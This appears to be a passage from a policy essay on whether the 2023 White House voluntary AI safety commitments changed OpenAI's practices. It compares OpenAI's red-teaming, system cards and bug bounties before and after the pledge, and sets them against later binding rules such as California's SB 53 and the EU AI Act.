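The wider reporting may not be due to the voluntary commitments, because OpenAI now also has legal duties. According to the website Enterprise DNA, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, a deadline that the White House text lacked. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with Californian and European Union rules. It includes manipulation among the risks OpenAI assesses, though the company calls its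 approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor it after release.

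## Whether voluntary pledges change what companies do

The effect of the 2023 commitments is easier to judge from the years before OpenAI had legal duties, but even that evidence is hard to interpret because OpenAI was already doing much of what it promised. Supporters of voluntary pledges see them as a quick first step towards regulation. Critics expect companies to break them under commercial pressure, and some fear that pledges take the place of regulation.

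### The case for pledges

Voluntary pledges can be obtained quickly. The White House announced these commitments less than three months after it called in the chief executives in May 2023. Emily Bender, a linguist who expected little from the commitments, suggested in Tech Brew (2023) that the administration had turned to the companies because a split Congress limited what it could do through legislation.

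Voluntary commitments are also flexible. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different ways of meeting them, pursue aims other than avoiding legal risk, and use one approach in countries with different legal systems. This flexibility mattered in 2023 because there was no agreed method for testing a model's dangerous abilities. The commitments describe such testing as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a law that fixed the methods then might have become outdated.

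Several people told Transformer that pledges let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. Shannon Kellogg, a vice-president of public policy at Amazon, said the commitments had become a foundation for work with governments around the world. The Biden administration built on them in its October 2023 executive order on AI. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might also ease worries about antitrust law, which competitors risk breaching when they discuss safety with one another.

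Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, argued in September 2024 that the approach was already working. Miller reports that Buchanan called the agreements a much-needed source of information and praised the companies' reports on new models, which often included tests for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). But OpenAI had published such tests for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it made the commitments.

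### The case against them

Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said the companies were "writing the exam by which they are evaluated". In a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies followed their internal policies or used credible methods. Both objections would hold even if every company acted in good faith, because outsiders would still be unable to tell.

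Other critics doubt that companies will keep acting in good faith under commercial pressure. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, made this argument to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) describes companies that need billions of dollars from investors, compete fiercely for staff and have no agreed standard for how much testing is enough, so that launch dates at some of them determine how much safety work gets done. She writes that her time on the board showed "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

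The testimony gives no example from OpenAI, but the GPT-4o tests, which were compressed into a week, fit the description. Toner did not oppose voluntary measures in principle, and a footnote calls policies like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework a helpful model for government oversight.

David Evan Harris, who worked on election interference and AI governance at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, told the same hearing that voluntary self-regulation "is a myth". *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024) gives an example from social media. In 2018 Facebook reduced the number of viral videos it showed, and TikTok took the opportunity to offer more of them. Facebook and Instagram later promoted similar short videos to win users back.

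An agreement among competitors is partly meant to solve this problem, since a company loses less by being careful if its rivals are careful too. The White House commitments covered most of OpenAI's main American competitors, but not Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer. A signatory that cut corners faced no penalty. Harris called the commitments "positive steps" but "not enough."

In discussing Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* (2026) also describes how one company loosening its safety commitments speeds up AI development, which gives other companies a reason to loosen theirs.

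Pledges may also do harm if they persuade people that someone has dealt with the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said companies could "ease the pressure to assert top-down control" by keeping their word, and treated this as a possible advantage. People who think the risks require laws would consider it a drawback.

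### What OpenAI did before and after July 2023

A company can keep a promise without changing what it does. Rishi Bommasani, who reviewed the companies' replies for MIT Technology Review, asked whether they would have done the same things without the commitments. For OpenAI, part of the answer is in its record before July 2023.

| Practice | Before the commitments | After the commitments |
|---|---|---|
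| Red-teaming by outsiders | More than 50 experts worked on GPT-4, with recruitment starting in August 2022 | More than 100 red-teamers worked on GPT-4o in 2024 |
| Self-replication tests | The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test on GPT-4 | OpenAI ran 100 trials on GPT-4o |
| Safety reports | OpenAI published a system card when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023 | Cards for DALL-E 3 and GPT-4's image abilities preceded their release in ChatGPT; GPT-4o's came 87 days after launch; GPT-4.1 had none |
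| Bug bounty | Rewards of $200 to $20,000 for security faults from 11 April 2023 | Public rewards for some unsafe behaviour from 25 March 2026 |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* contained most of what the public reporting commitment would later require. It described the red-teaming and the model's biases and remaining faults. It also reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding one type of hallucination and 29 points higher on another. OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in its choice of red-teamers, who tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries.

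The card and the first commitment also cover similar risks, including weapons, cyber attacks, interaction with other systems, self-replication and bias. The White House negotiated the text with OpenAI within four months after the card came out, so the commitments may partly describe what OpenAI was already doing. The DeepLearning.AI article made the same point about the leading companies in general.

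The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped to launch five days after the announcement, is more likely to be a real effect of the pledges. But four companies could hardly have organised an industry body that quickly. They had probably planned it during the talks with the White House, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the pledges from that of the negotiations. OpenAI also later agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to its models, but the institute did not exist until after July 2023.

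OpenAI has sometimes named the commitments as a reason for its actions, most clearly in a 2024 advertisement for an insider risk investigator, which linked the job to the White House commitments. The advertisement suggests that the people who decided on staffing knew about the promise. But OpenAI might have hired an investigator anyway, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has its own reasons to stop employees from stealing it.

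OpenAI's reports were less timely after it made the commitments than before. The commitments may still have had some effect, because the reports might have been even later without them. But the July 2023 text covers only models beyond the industry frontier, so a company can publish no report on a widely used model without clearly breaking the promise. OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 no system card on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

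The commitments probably had a modest effect on OpenAI. They may have encouraged it to continue some existing practices and to cooperate more with competitors and government. There is little sign that they led OpenAI to start testing its models or reporting the results.

### Why early signatories scored higher

Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten signatories averaged 40.7%. These figures might suggest that signing early or joining the forum made companies behave better.

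The two comparisons overlap almost entirely, because all six forum members were also July signatories. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average, so signing early did not guarantee a high score.

Rather than choosing the first seven companies at random, the White House also began with leading developers, which were more likely to already have red-teams, safety researchers and detailed reports. Some later signatories largely do not build their own models, so they had less to test or protect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They doubt that the first group's extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring.

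Forum membership also raised the scores directly. Seven companies earned a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, largely because they were in the forum. That point is worth only 3.3 percentage points, so it explains about a tenth of the gap between members and non-members. The forum may also have influenced what companies do, since it publishes technical reports intended partly to help them meet voluntary commitments.

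To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, and they counted actions from the beginning of 2023, months before the pledge.

### How to write better commitments

Wang and colleagues recommend three changes to future commitments.

Each commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. This would have settled several disputes about OpenAI. For example, a public reporting commitment could have required a system card on the day of release, with a list of suitable uses. But precision reduces the flexibility that makes pledges attractive, and companies might refuse to sign a stricter text. Wang and colleagues think governments can say what they want without being too prescriptive, with the details in an appendix.

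The 2023 commitments were nearly the same for OpenAI as for companies that mostly use other developers' models. Wang and colleagues propose separate commitments for each company or for each role in the supply chain. They cite the White House's September 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which OpenAI also joined. Meta and Microsoft have different duties under those commitments because they run different platforms.

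Companies should regularly publish what they have done about each commitment, for instance in a report six months after signing, so that the public can check whether they kept it. Wang and colleagues want these reports to show whether the promise changed a company's behaviour, which would help to answer Bommasani's question.

Their example of good practice, a web page on which Anthropic tracks its own commitments, has limits as a model. In the version of 19 November 2024, Anthropic (2024) listed the 2023 White House commitments among eight sets it had joined. It labelled each activity with related commitments, such as those of the G7 countries, but never with the White House ones. Readers therefore could not tell which activity was meant to fulfil which of the eight promises to the White House.

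The 2023 commitments then disappeared from the page, as People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that March. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the removal was unintentional and that the company still followed the commitments. The page at least made the change visible. OpenAI has published occasional updates on its commitments, but these are harder to compare over time than dated versions of a page.

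### The 2024 election accord

Companies had regular chances to report on a later pledge. In February 2024, OpenAI and 26 other companies signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in elections. It also contained eight commitments, including one to be transparent with the public. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined how the companies had followed through. The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, used the companies' replies to Senator Mark Warner, their updates on the accord's website and their answers to its own questions.

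About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half provided an update for the website or answered the center. On average, their reports addressed only 66.4% of the commitments. OpenAI was one of six companies that responded all three times, and it reported progress on several commitments.

This resembles OpenAI's record on the White House commitments, where it was also more forthcoming than most signatories. The evidence is similarly weak. The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without checking them and said outsiders often could not verify them. Its best rating was "commitment met per self-report".

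The results suggest that giving companies opportunities to report is not enough unless they are required to use them. The Brennan Center therefore went further than Wang and colleagues, proposing that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society. Toner also asked Congress to support outside audits, because an auditor can examine confidential information that a company could not safely publish. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Transformer that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

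### The binding rules of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI now has legal duties that overlap with many of its 2023 promises. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

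The table compares the commitments with the main duties of a large developer such as OpenAI under the two laws.

| 2023 commitment | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Publish how it assesses catastrophic risks, and summarise the results | Evaluate the most powerful models, including by adversarial testing |
| Information sharing | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Report serious incidents to the Commission |
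| Security of model weights | Publish how it secures unreleased weights | Protect the most powerful models against cyber attacks |
| Third-party reporting of faults | No duty to offer a bounty | No duty to offer a bounty |
| Marking of AI-made audio and images | No duty | Mark AI-made audio, images, video and text |
| Public reporting | Publish a report by the time of release | Publish a summary of training data; give other documentation to regulators and business users |
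| Research on societal risks | No duty | No duty to carry out research |
| Society's greatest challenges | No duty | No duty |

SB 53 does most to strengthen the public reporting commitment. It sets a deadline and requires the report to state the model's intended uses, which Wang and colleagues could not find in OpenAI's publications. It also applies whether or not a stronger model is already on the market. But the law covers only models above its computing threshold, and it does not require reports to discuss bias or ordinary weaknesses in performance, which the 2023 commitment covers.

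California's SB 53 also partly addresses Strait's complaint. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Nonnecke's objection still applies because the company writes the framework itself. Voluntary policies continue alongside the legally required ones. Anthropic, for example, has one document for complying with SB 53 and another for safety practices that may go beyond the law.

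The US federal government has kept to a nominally voluntary approach. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order directing agencies to set up a voluntary protocol for testing new models before release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI later that month to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", but the company initially limited the release.

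OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government had in practice created a licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In one respect, the new framework offers the public less than the 2023 commitments did. It gives the government early access to models, but in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose how it works.
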